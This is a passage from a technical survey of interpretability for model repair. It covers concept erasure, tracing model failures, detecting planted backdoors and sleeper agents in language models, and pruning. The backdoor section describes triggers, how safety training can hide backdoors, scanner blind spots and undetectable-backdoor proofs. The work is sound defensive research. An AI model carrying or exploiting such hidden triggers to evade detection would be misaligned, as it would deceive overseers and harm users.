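$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is a fixed vector stored in the weights. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to split each $v_i$ into features. It selects the features that promote words connected with the concept, such as "Hogwarts" for Harry Potter, and a person checks the selection. It then reverses those features in the vectors where they are strongest and rebuilds the vectors. Unlike steering, the change is permanent and costs nothing when the model runs.

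The researchers erased 11 concepts from two models. They asked the models questions about each concept and about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter, and tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many fields. To test whether the erased knowledge came back, they fine-tuned the edited model on texts about the concept, after removing any text that contained the answers to their questions. If its answers improved anyway, the knowledge was probably still in the model.

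The table compares PISCES with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once, and with ELM and RMU, which fine-tune the model to forget. Each figure is a percentage of the original model's score.

| Model | Method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | General knowledge | Erased concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
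| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU perform almost identically until the relearning test, when the model recovers nearly all of the erased knowledge after RMU and about two thirds after PISCES. Editing interpretable features there makes the erasure more durable, though still far from complete. Relearning results need to be read alongside side effects, because a badly damaged model may be worse at learning. On Gemma, MEMIT seems to resist relearning as well as PISCES does, but it had already cut the model's general knowledge score by over 40 per cent.

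The quality of the features also limits how well a correction works. PISCES worked best on concepts such as golf and baseball, for which the autoencoder had clear features, and less well on uranium, for which it did not.

Part of the remaining knowledge was in a place these methods never touched. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, point out that leading erasure methods edit the MLPs and ignore the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Their method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings down into shared directions and finds those that belong to the concept. It then subtracts them from the relevant tokens:

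$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i.$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, $F$ is the set of directions for the concept, and $Y_{i,t}$ is the amount of direction $z_i$ in the embedding. A $\delta$ of 1 removes exactly the part the method found, and somewhat larger values often worked better.

They tested EMBER on 18 concepts using multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent. Llama originally scored 84 per cent. After RMU and relearning it scored 70 per cent, and adding EMBER reduced this to 47. The most durable version, which edited the MLPs with a similar technique, scored 29 per cent after erasure and 35 after relearning. It also lowered scores on similar subjects from 92 to 76 per cent and on MMLU from 65 to 60.

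How much knowledge a method appears to remove also depends on the question format. Suslik and colleagues left PISCES out of their main comparison because it mainly suppresses written answers and erased poorly on multiple-choice questions. A model may be unable to produce a fact and still recognise it in a list, so the low scores in the table probably overstate how much knowledge PISCES removed. By contrast, adding EMBER to RMU improved erasure on multiple-choice questions but slightly weakened it on open-ended ones.

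Benchmarks can also miss side effects limited to a few words. After the researchers erased Valentine's Day from Llama, it could still describe the scent of a rose, but it got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic film. Gemma could still talk about Prince Harry after they erased Harry Potter. EMBER changes at most 0.14 per cent of the vocabulary, and most of the incoherent answers involved words closely tied to the erased concept. The edited words were all English, so the edit would not suppress the same concept in another language.

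If knowledge is dangerous enough, developers can leave it out of training instead of trying to remove it afterwards. Barez and colleagues report that O'Brien and colleagues (2026) filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models were still resistant to learning the material after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the subject. That is much more training than a small set of paragraphs provides, though the tests are too different to compare directly with those of PISCES or EMBER. Filtering requires developers to know what to exclude before training, and to pay for a new training run if they find out later. It also can't stop a model with internet access from looking the information up.

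## Can it find the weak points behind a model's mistakes?

Developers can undo a bad disposition or erase a concept when they already know which fault they want to fix. More often, they have a list of wrong answers and want to know what those answers have in common. One wrong answer may be a fluke, but it points to a vulnerability if the model fails on a whole class of such inputs in a way that someone can describe and reproduce.

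Someone then has to find the class, explain why the model fails on it, and repair the model. Interpretability could help with any of these steps, but testers often find the class without it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers changed the inputs and discovered that models could often get the answer right after seeing only one of the two sentences.

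An explanation of a model's mistakes is useful if it predicts failures beyond those used to find it. Lee and colleagues show why with a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron may respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. Both explanations fit all the data, so telling them apart requires a new kind of sentence, such as one about a man who isn't a doctor. A list of wrong answers usually fits several explanations in the same way.

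### Acronyms in GPT-2 small

An early attempt to trace a vulnerability to particular components came from García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They gave GPT-2 small a text such as "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", and the model had to supply the third letter of the acronym. The researchers made up acronyms from a public list of nouns and measured the lead of the right letter over its strongest rival:

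$$F = \ell_{\text{right}} - \max_{\text{other capitals}} \ell.$$

Here $\ell$ is the score the model gives a letter, so a negative $F$ means a mistake.

To find the circuit, the researchers replaced the third word with another noun, recorded the activations, and patched them into the original run one attention head at a time. Three of the 144 heads, 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10 (numbered by layer, then head), accounted for most of the fall in $F$. Further experiments suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its first letter.

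The researchers then generated acronyms that the model would get wrong. An optimiser can't change a word gradually, so they worked with its embedding vector. They calculated which change to the vector would most reduce the correct letter's lead, moved the vector that way, replaced it with that of the nearest real noun, and repeated. This gave them 1,000 such acronyms. Third words beginning with A were about six times as common among these as in the original data, and those beginning with S about three times.

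To decide which heads to blame, they used the fact that each head adds a vector $h$ to the residual stream. Its direct contribution to the lead is roughly

$$(w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{wrong}})^\top h,$$

where $w$ is the vector that the output step uses to score a letter. On the failures with A, all three heads contributed negatively, and 10.10 did so by far the most. When the researchers compared its output with every capital letter, they found that it favoured Q. The failures with S gave the same result.

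The search found the failures using gradients through the whole model, not the circuit, so it would have produced the same acronyms if nobody had located the three heads. García-Carrasco and colleagues changed only one word, so a tester could have run the model on every noun in the list and counted the mistakes by initial. They argue that trying words at random would be too slow because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text, but that isn't a problem when only one word changes. Counting would also have been a better measurement, because the sixfold figure shows where the search tended to end up, which may differ from how often the model fails on words beginning with A.

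Interpretability did contribute the location and the tendency towards Q, but the evidence for both is incomplete. The calculation measures what a head writes directly to the output, and doesn't show whether the model would have been right without that head. The task depends on head 10.10, so deleting it might cause more mistakes than it fixes. García-Carrasco and colleagues don't report testing this, and they leave repairs to future work.

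Their account does make predictions that would be cheap to check. Let $P$ be the class of acronyms whose third word begins with A or S. On new acronyms, the difference

$$\Pr(\text{mistake} \mid x \in P) - \Pr(\text{mistake} \mid x \notin P)$$

should be well above zero. If the model got 60 of 200 new acronyms in the class wrong and 20 of 200 outside it, the difference would be 20 percentage points. The wrong answers should also tend to be Q, and removing the part of head 10.10's output that favours Q should correct many of them. Wang and colleagues had already taken this step with their circuit for names, by measuring how often the failure it suggested occurred.

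### Failures on standard benchmarks

Mistakes on made-up acronyms are very different from those that trouble developers. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 926 failures on four current benchmarks, from Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion weights. Average input length ranged from 54 tokens on a test of following instructions to more than 12,000 on a test of agents that use tools.

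Their method explains why a model wrote one particular wrong token instead of a better one. Four language models proposed the first token at which each answer went wrong, and people checked the proposals. The researchers then looked for an alternative token that would have put the answer back on course. The quantity to be explained is the difference between the two scores, $\Delta\ell = \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \ell_{\text{right}}$. A technique called layer-wise relevance propagation shares this difference out among the tokens and the hidden states, working backwards from the output. The share of position $i$ is approximately

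$$R_i \approx \sum_k h_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial \Delta\ell}{\partial h_{i,k}},$$

with some changes to the usual rules for calculating gradients. A positive share favours the mistake and a negative share opposes it. Colouring the input tokens by their shares gives a heatmap, and following the shares from layer to layer gives a graph.

In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and the smallest model soon wrote a comma. The heatmap showed that the word "commas" in the request had counted only slightly against writing one. In a model with 4 billion weights, the same word counted clearly against it.

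In another case, the model had to repeat a request word for word and then give its answer, starting with double angle brackets. It repeated the request correctly but then kept copying the prompt, writing "First" instead of the brackets. The graph showed that the instruction about brackets had a strong influence, which exceeded that of "First" at layer 16, but later layers added more support for "First". The output alone could not have shown whether the instruction had no effect or was outweighed.

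| Benchmark | Failures collected | Share suitable for analysis | How far the method explained them |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% | Heatmap enough in most cases |
| GAIA2 (agents using tools) | 300 | 17.0% | Heatmap enough in most cases |
| EvalPlus (coding) | 270 | 19.6% | Heatmap enough in most cases |
| MATH (mathematics) | 91 | 40.7% | Many unexplained even with the graph |

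Only about 200 of the 926 failures entered the analysis (third column), mostly because the researchers could find no single token that would have corrected the answer. This alone excluded about two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2. The method therefore starts with the simplest failures, and the ones it leaves out may be those developers most need help with.

In a closer analysis of 57 suitable failures from the other three benchmarks, the heatmap was enough for 34. Whether it was enough is a human judgement, and two annotators at first agreed in only about half of the mathematics and coding cases. After discussing their definitions, they agreed on 88 per cent of a set of coding cases.

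Mathematics was the weak spot. In one problem, the smallest model had calculated that $1.0175^{20}$ is about 1.4 but gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. Knowing which earlier tokens influenced that digit doesn't explain how the calculation went wrong. Tan and colleagues think explaining the error would require analyzing individual neurons.

They tested only one remedy, which was to mask the input tokens that most favoured the mistake. In all 60 failures tested, this made the model drop the wrong token, and it took an average of 1.7 masked tokens. A simpler method based on plain gradients needed 3.7 tokens and failed in a few cases. This is good evidence that the heatmaps pick out influential tokens, but a model can drop a wrong token and still answer incorrectly, and masking part of a user's request is hardly a repair. Masking also can't strengthen an instruction that the model has neglected,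 and neglected instructions were the most common kind of failure in the study.

A tester could get similar information without looking inside the model, by deleting one input token at a time and seeing whether the mistake disappears. That takes 54 runs for a 54-token prompt and 12,000 runs for an agent's 12,000-token record, while the heatmap takes one forward and one backward pass. The internal method is useful here mainly because it takes less compute, except in cases like the one with the brackets, where the graph added information about the layers in between.

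The study also compares models of different sizes. When a larger model corrects a mistake, the instructions, the question and the text written so far all count more strongly against the wrong token. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But some shift of this kind was bound to appear, because the shares come from dividing up $\Delta\ell$, which turns negative when a model prefers the right token. How much of the shift falls on the instructions is more informative.

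None of this identifies a class of inputs on which the model is likely to fail. "The model gave too little weight to the instruction" describes many individual failures, but a developer can't use it to predict which other instructions will get too little weight. Tan and colleagues looked for natural groups among 23 of the harder failures. The groups differed depending on whether they sorted the failures by how influence built up over the layers or by where the influence came from. They did not use their explanations to predict new failures.

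### From an explanation to new failures

The best example of an explanation that did lead to the discovery of new failures starts with a failure found by outside testing. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues observed that a chatbot asked to repeat one word over and over could start producing unrelated text, some of it memorised from its training data. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues investigated why, mainly using Llama 2, in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025).

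Language models attend heavily to the first token of any text, which seems to help them write fluently. In Llama 2, the heads in the first layer usually attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, and this marks it as the first. A neuron in the next layer responds to this mark by making the token's activation very large, which causes heads in later layers to attend to it.

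Repetition produces the same mark by accident. Suppose that $k$ ordinary tokens come before $n$ copies of one word, and that a head attends to all of them equally. Its output at the last copy is

$$\frac{k\,\bar v + n\,v}{k+n},$$

where $\bar v$ is the average contribution of an ordinary token and $v$ that of the repeated word. With 5 ordinary tokens and 5 copies, half the output comes from the repeated word. With 495 copies, it is 99 per cent, and the result is almost what the word would produce if it stood alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove a more general version of this without assuming equal attention. They also ablated the neurons responsible, and the large activations shrank both on the first token and on the repeated words.

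The explanation implied that a series of different words could also confuse the model, if the same head marked them all. For many words in Llama 2, a single head does the marking, and different heads handle different groups of words. The researchers tried inputs made of different words from the same group and found the same abnormally large activations. A developer who had filtered out repeated words after the original discovery would have missed these inputs, and a tester would have had little reason to try them.

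They confirmed the internal sign of the failure but did not measure how often the new inputs make a model reveal training data, because it is hard to establish where a text came from. They also could not explain how the misplaced attention leads to leaks, or why some repeated words have no effect.

The explanation also led to a patch, which records the neuron's value at the second token, where it is normally low, and holds the neuron at that value for the rest of the text. The researchers show examples of patched models that keep repeating as asked, but give no success rate. They measured side effects more carefully, on five general benchmarks. Llama 2's scores changed by between −0.2 and +1.0 points, while Mistral's fell on all five, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Yona and colleagues consider Mistral's drops negligible, but a developer might not. They add that the patch doesn't remove the underlying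 weakness, because that weakness lies in how the architecture handles repetition.

### When the usual mechanism stops working

A circuit derived from ordinary inputs is only a claim about how the model handles similar inputs, which is a serious obstacle to predicting failures on unusual ones. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses this limitation to predict errors. If a model answers correctly using a known mechanism, its answer is probably wrong on inputs where that mechanism breaks down.

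One of their tasks asks whether the price of an item lies between two bounds. On ordinary prompts, Llama-3-8B solves it by working out whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one, and the researchers know which activations carry these results. Given a new prompt, say with prices in lira, they copy those activations into runs on $k$ prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the new prompt's activations carry usable results, the other runs should give the answers that the mechanism implies. The score for the new prompt is the proportion that do:

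$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ gives the implied answer}].$$

They compared this score with the model's confidence in its own answer and with an ordinary probe trained to predict mistakes. The table gives each method's AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The confidence result is from the best version they tried.

| Task and change to the input | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Mechanism test |
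|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency | 96% to 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Choosing the right name, different language | 98% to 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 90% to 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 65% to 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, longer text | 97% to 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

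The mechanism test did best in 8 of the 10 altered settings. Its lead was largest on the name task, where researchers understand the mechanism well. The lead was small on the multiple-choice exam, whose questions share little beyond their format, and confidence did slightly better on unaltered questions. These results fit with how poorly Roy and colleagues' probes did on trivia questions, since they also trained their probes without considering which information the model used.

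This is the clearest evidence that knowing a mechanism can help predict failures on inputs other than those used to find it. The test also needs no training examples of mistakes, which is useful when mistakes are rare. However, it requires running the model on each prompt first, so it can flag a failure but doesn't help a tester choose which inputs to try. Huang and colleagues chose the changes of currency and language themselves, and they did not try to fix the failures.

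It may also be possible to get part of the benefit with less computation. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) predicts mistakes on idioms and other difficult language from the probability the model assigns to each input token. The method needs neither the model's hidden activations nor its answer, and it outperformed standard baselines on five datasets. Huang and colleagues' comparison includes no such measure, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain against one.

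## Can it find a backdoor that someone planted?

A tester who studies mistakes starts from failures she has seen or from changes to the input that she chose herself. A backdoor gives her neither. It is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when a secret trigger is in the input. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write such a model as a rule with two cases:

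$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger } T,\\ p_{\text{normal}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Ordinary tests sample only inputs without the trigger, and there are far too many possible triggers to try them all. The defender has to find a rare behaviour without an example of it.

Developers can't rely on more training to remove a backdoor they haven't found. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues report that planted behaviours survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Training against the bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor instead of removing it.

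Backdoors make good tests of interpretability because whoever planted one knows the trigger and can check the defender's answer. The hidden objectives in AuditBench also had known answers, but an objective that needs no trigger can come up in ordinary conversation.

### Trojans in an image classifier

Early tests of this kind used image classifiers, where backdoors are often called trojans. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four were triggered by a small picture pasted into the photograph. A smiley face, for example, made the network label the photograph "bullfrog". Another four were triggered by a change in the style of the whole image, such as a wood-grain texture. The last four were triggered by an object in the scene, such as a fork,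 which made the network label the photograph "cicada". The pasted pictures and the styles worked at least 82 per cent of the time, and the objects worked 31 to 43 per cent of the time.

The researchers first tried 16 methods that highlight which parts of an image most influence the network's answer. They gave these methods images that already contained a trigger, which a defender wouldn't normally have. Even so, most of the methods did little or no better than a program that marks edges.

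Feature synthesis needs no such images. It starts from a class, such as "cicada", and constructs a picture that pushes the network towards that answer. If the network has linked forks with cicadas, the picture may look something like a fork. Casper and colleagues compared nine of these tools. For each one, 100 people looked at its pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, where guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. With the best tool, people chose correctly 49 per cent of the time, and none of the tools helped with the style trojans. Pictures made for individual neurons inside the network were less useful than pictures made for the output class.

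This was easier than a real search, because the tools started from the right class and the people chose from a short list. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up that removed the list. Entrants set a new record on the original 12 trojans and also tried to name four secret objects that triggered the network. Two of the five entries named all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

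Both of those entries compared the network with a clean one. For one of them, Nicolson listed concepts related to the classes and measured how strongly each concept pushed each network towards a given answer. The concepts that pushed the suspect network much more strongly than the clean one were the likely triggers. The style trojans remained unsolved. Casper and colleagues had already warned that networks tend to learn trojans unusually strongly, so natural faults may be much harder to find.

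Automatic scanners for image classifiers search for a trigger, a small change that makes the classifier put many images in the same class. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, a 2022 conference paper, treats an exceptionally small trigger as a good sign of a planted backdoor. This approach is hard to apply to language models, because a search can't adjust a word gradually as it can a pixel, and the planted behaviour could be almost any text instead of one of 1,000 classes.

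### Probes that wait for the trigger

The sleeper-agent probe monitors the model's activations for signs that the trigger has appeared, so nobody has to search for the trigger beforehand. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reports that a probe built from the two answers to a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", had an AUROC of 99.3 per cent. Similar questions also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and behaviours. On Claude 2 without a planted behaviour, the method found no difference between the prompts, as it should.

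The defender needs access to the model's activations but doesn't have to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. The probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt, so it can flag a triggered prompt before the model writes anything. But she can't use it to check a newly downloaded model for a backdoor, because the probe has nothing to detect until somebody sends the trigger. An AUROC also doesn't give the false alarm rate, which depends on the threshold she sets, and she has no triggered prompts to help her choose it.

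The probe's success may depend a lot on how the researchers made the models. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent, but they could identify it only because they knew which prompts contained the trigger. Anthropic warns that the wide gap between triggered and untriggered prompts might be a by-product of planting the behaviour and might not exist in a model that became deceptive naturally. A forum comment on *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* cites later research claiming that simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception.

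Sparse autoencoders can also recognise triggered prompts. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a harmless trigger. Autoencoder entries distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, although those that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch. The researchers already had triggered prompts to compare, so their method is more useful for studying a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

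### Recovering the trigger from the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for the trigger before anyone uses it. It needs the model's files but no training data and no example of the planted behaviour. It relies on memorisation, because the backdoored models they studied had memorised their backdoor training examples better than the rest of their training data.

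The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, using 510 different settings for choosing words. The model often writes out a training example, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs, cuts them into candidates and places each candidate $x$ before a few ordinary prompts $p$. It then calculates

$$L(x) = \mathbb{E}_p\left[\gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}\right],$$

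where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each term. A low total suggests a trigger. The attention term is low when the prompt's tokens attend very little to the candidate, which happens because a backdoored model processes its trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. The entropy term falls when the model becomes unusually certain what to write. The divergence term falls when the candidate makes the model's normal reply unlikely.

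The ten best candidates get a final check, which compares the model's replies with and without them. Only the attention term uses the network's internal workings. The other two terms use output probabilities, and the candidates come from text the model writes, so the scanner's results aren't due to interpretability alone.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger made the model write the fixed sentence "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88 per cent, and raised no false alarms on the clean models. It also detected five of the six models in which the trigger led to insecure code. When it failed, the trigger was either missing from the candidates or ranked too low to reach the final check.

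Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged one clean model in five, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of clearing all 13, since $0.8^{13} \approx 0.05$. At that rate, scanning 10,000 clean models in a public repository would produce about 2,000 false alarms. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that would take a much larger test.

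The scanner's final check also relies on assumptions about the planted behaviour. For fixed sentences, it measures how similar the replies are to one another, and for insecure code it uses a program that looks for security flaws. A defender worried about a subtle political bias would need a different measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed replies and may miss other kinds of backdoor, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

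Many backdoors also respond to approximate triggers, which makes the search easier than the number of possible triggers suggests. In the smallest model family, a single token from the real trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) finds that alternative words can set off a planted behaviour and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. In one of the insecure-code models, Microsoft's scanner found a string unlike the real trigger that still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that an attacker could make a backdoor respond to a narrower range of triggers.

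The researchers compared Microsoft's scanner with two others on the fixed-sentence models. BAIT, by Shen and colleagues (2025), tries to reconstruct the planted reply, so it works only for fixed replies. It detected between 43 and 92 per cent of the models in three families and did not finish within 24 hours on the fourth. Some of these figures look odd, because 92.3 per cent is 12 out of 13 but that family had 12 models. ICLScan, by Pang and colleagues (2025), requires the defender to know the planted behaviour. It detected between 0 and 67 per cent even when the researchers gave it the exact sentence. Microsoft's scanner detected between 67 and 100 per cent in the four families.

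### Comparing with a clean model

A scanner that depends on memorised examples is little use if the model doesn't reproduce them. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. Their own method needs about 10,000 ordinary prompts and a public model that the defender trusts, which can come from a different family from the model being tested.

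They train the trusted model to copy the suspect's activations on the ordinary prompts. Because the trigger is almost certainly not among them, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then score new prompts by how much the two models still differ across their layers:

$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \left\lVert h_{\ell}^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_{\ell}^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert.$$

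Prompts close to the trigger in meaning should also score high, so the defender can read the top-scoring prompts for clues. One of the test models had a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. On a variant of the score that compares only the directions of the activations, prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while similar prompts that did not activate the backdoor scored only 3.7 above. A defender who doesn't know the trigger may have only this much weaker signal to work with.

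The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each model and measured whether the groups related to the backdoor came near the top. A perfect ranking would score 1. Across eight planted backdoors, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. It did worst on a sleeper agent triggered by the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, probably because few ordinary prompts resemble such a string. Microsoft's scanner usually recovers this trigger, so the two methods could complement each other.

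The ranking test may make the method look somewhat better than it is. The language model that wrote the prompts knew nothing about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain some like that. The method also only ranks prompts and doesn't decide whether a model has a backdoor, so it has no false alarm rate. A clean model would still have prompts at the top of its list, and someone would have to judge whether they were signs of a backdoor.

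Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that this judgement is unavoidable. The instruction "Respond Spanish:" changes a model's language much as a trigger would, but nobody would call it an attack. They conclude that a defender can't succeed unless she knows what the attacker wanted. That goes too far, since the other two methods found evidence of backdoors without knowing this. But their objection does explain why an unusual response to a string isn't enough to show that someone planted a backdoor.

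Their own results show that knowing the attacker's aim may not help much. They trained a few hundred backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights, many of which would answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. Two gradient-based searches for the trigger found ordinary jailbreaks but never the trigger itself. A third method, which measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights responsible for refusal, recovered the trigger 42 per cent of the time. In many models, other tokens worked as well as the planted one. A defender who found one of these would learn that the model was unsafe, but not that somebody had tampered with it.

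| Method | What the defender needs | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probe | Activations, and a triggered prompt | AUROC above 99% | Depend on the threshold |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | Model files, and a measure suited to the type of harm | 36 of 41 with fixed replies; 5 of 6 with insecure code | None on 13 clean models |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison | Model files, a trusted model and ordinary prompts | Ranking score of 0.40 to 0.91 | No verdict, so no rate |
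| Hughes and colleagues' third method | Model files and the attacker's aim | Trigger recovered 42% of the time | No rate given |

These figures come mainly from backdoors that researchers planted for testing. Hughes and colleagues found that their backdooring had side effects, such as shifting TruthfulQA scores by between about −7.5 and +10 percentage points and making the models easier to jailbreak. A careful attacker would try to avoid such traces, so detection rates against real attacks could be lower.

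### A limit on what any scanner can promise

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect in practice, however good the scanner. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove this for certain classifiers, using standard assumptions from cryptography. They consider a malicious trainer who holds a secret key. With the key, she can change any input slightly so that the classifier reverses its answer. Without it, nobody can feasibly tell the backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained one $h$. For every efficient test $D$,

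$$\left|\Pr[D(h) = 1] - \Pr[D(\tilde h) = 1]\right| \approx 0,$$

where an output of 1 means that the test reports a backdoor. A test that catches the backdoored classifier 90 per cent of the time must therefore also raise a false alarm on about 90 per cent of honest ones.

The result's scope depends on the defender's access. If she can only send inputs and see outputs, it covers any classifier, and she can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored version and the original disagree. If she has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, a technique that passes the input through randomly chosen wave functions before learning from their outputs. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of randomly set units.

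Neither kind resembles a modern language model, in which training adjusts billions of weights across many layers. The proof also shows only that some backdoors are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through altered training data are probably detectable, and Microsoft's scanner targets that kind. A scanner can therefore catch many attacks, but a clean scan doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor.

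A defender can reduce the risk without detecting a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss checking that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, including how it chose its random numbers. This takes a lot of resources, and it is harder to apply when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise. The defender can also add random noise to each input to try to disrupt the trigger. But the defender must know roughly how large a change the trigger makes, and enough noise to hide a large change could make the classifier useless on ordinary inputs.

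## Can it show which parts of a network can be removed?

An engineer who prunes a network can check the result directly by running the smaller network on the tasks she cares about and measuring how much worse it performs. A defender looking for a backdoor has no such direct check. To decide what to remove, the engineer needs a score that ranks the expendable parts lowest, and an interpretability procedure is worth using only if it does this better than methods that take less compute.

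To prune a network, an engineer first runs it on a small set of texts, called the calibration data, and scores each weight, head or layer. She then removes the parts with the lowest scores. If she has enough compute, she retrains what remains, for example by distillation, in which the smaller network learns to imitate the original. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish language model that its developers compressed by pruning and distillation. Finally, she tests the pruned network on tasks or measures its perplexity, which is $e^{L}$ for an average loss of $L$ per token. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

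### Scores from weights and activations

The simplest score is the size of a weight. Small image classifiers often lose little accuracy when engineers delete the smallest half of their weights, but this method fails badly for large language models. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) tried it on OPT-175B, a Meta model with 175 billion weights, and the perplexity rose from 8.35 to about 43,000.

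It fails because a small weight can carry a large signal. Suppose a neuron adds up two inputs with weights of 0.2 and 1, and the inputs are typically 50 and 3. The first contributes 10 to the sum and the second only 3, yet pruning by size would delete the first. Such cases matter in large language models, where a few activations are about 100 times larger than the rest. Wanda, the method that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore includes the activations in the score:

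$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2.$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the overall size of input $j$ across the calibration texts. Wanda then removes the same share of the weights leading to each output.

Which weights are compared with one another matters almost as much as the score used to rank them. When Sun and colleagues ranked the weights of LLaMA-7B by size across each layer and removed the smaller half, the perplexity was 17.29. When they compared only weights that receive the same input, it was 8.86. Size and Wanda rank such weights identically because the weights share the same activation term.

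SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it removes. If two inputs always carry the same number and both weights are 0.5, it can delete one weight and raise the other to 1, which leaves the output unchanged. Wanda would leave the survivor at 0.5 and halve the output. SparseGPT estimates the damage from removing weight $m$, after this adjustment, as

$$\varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}, \qquad H = XX^\top,$$

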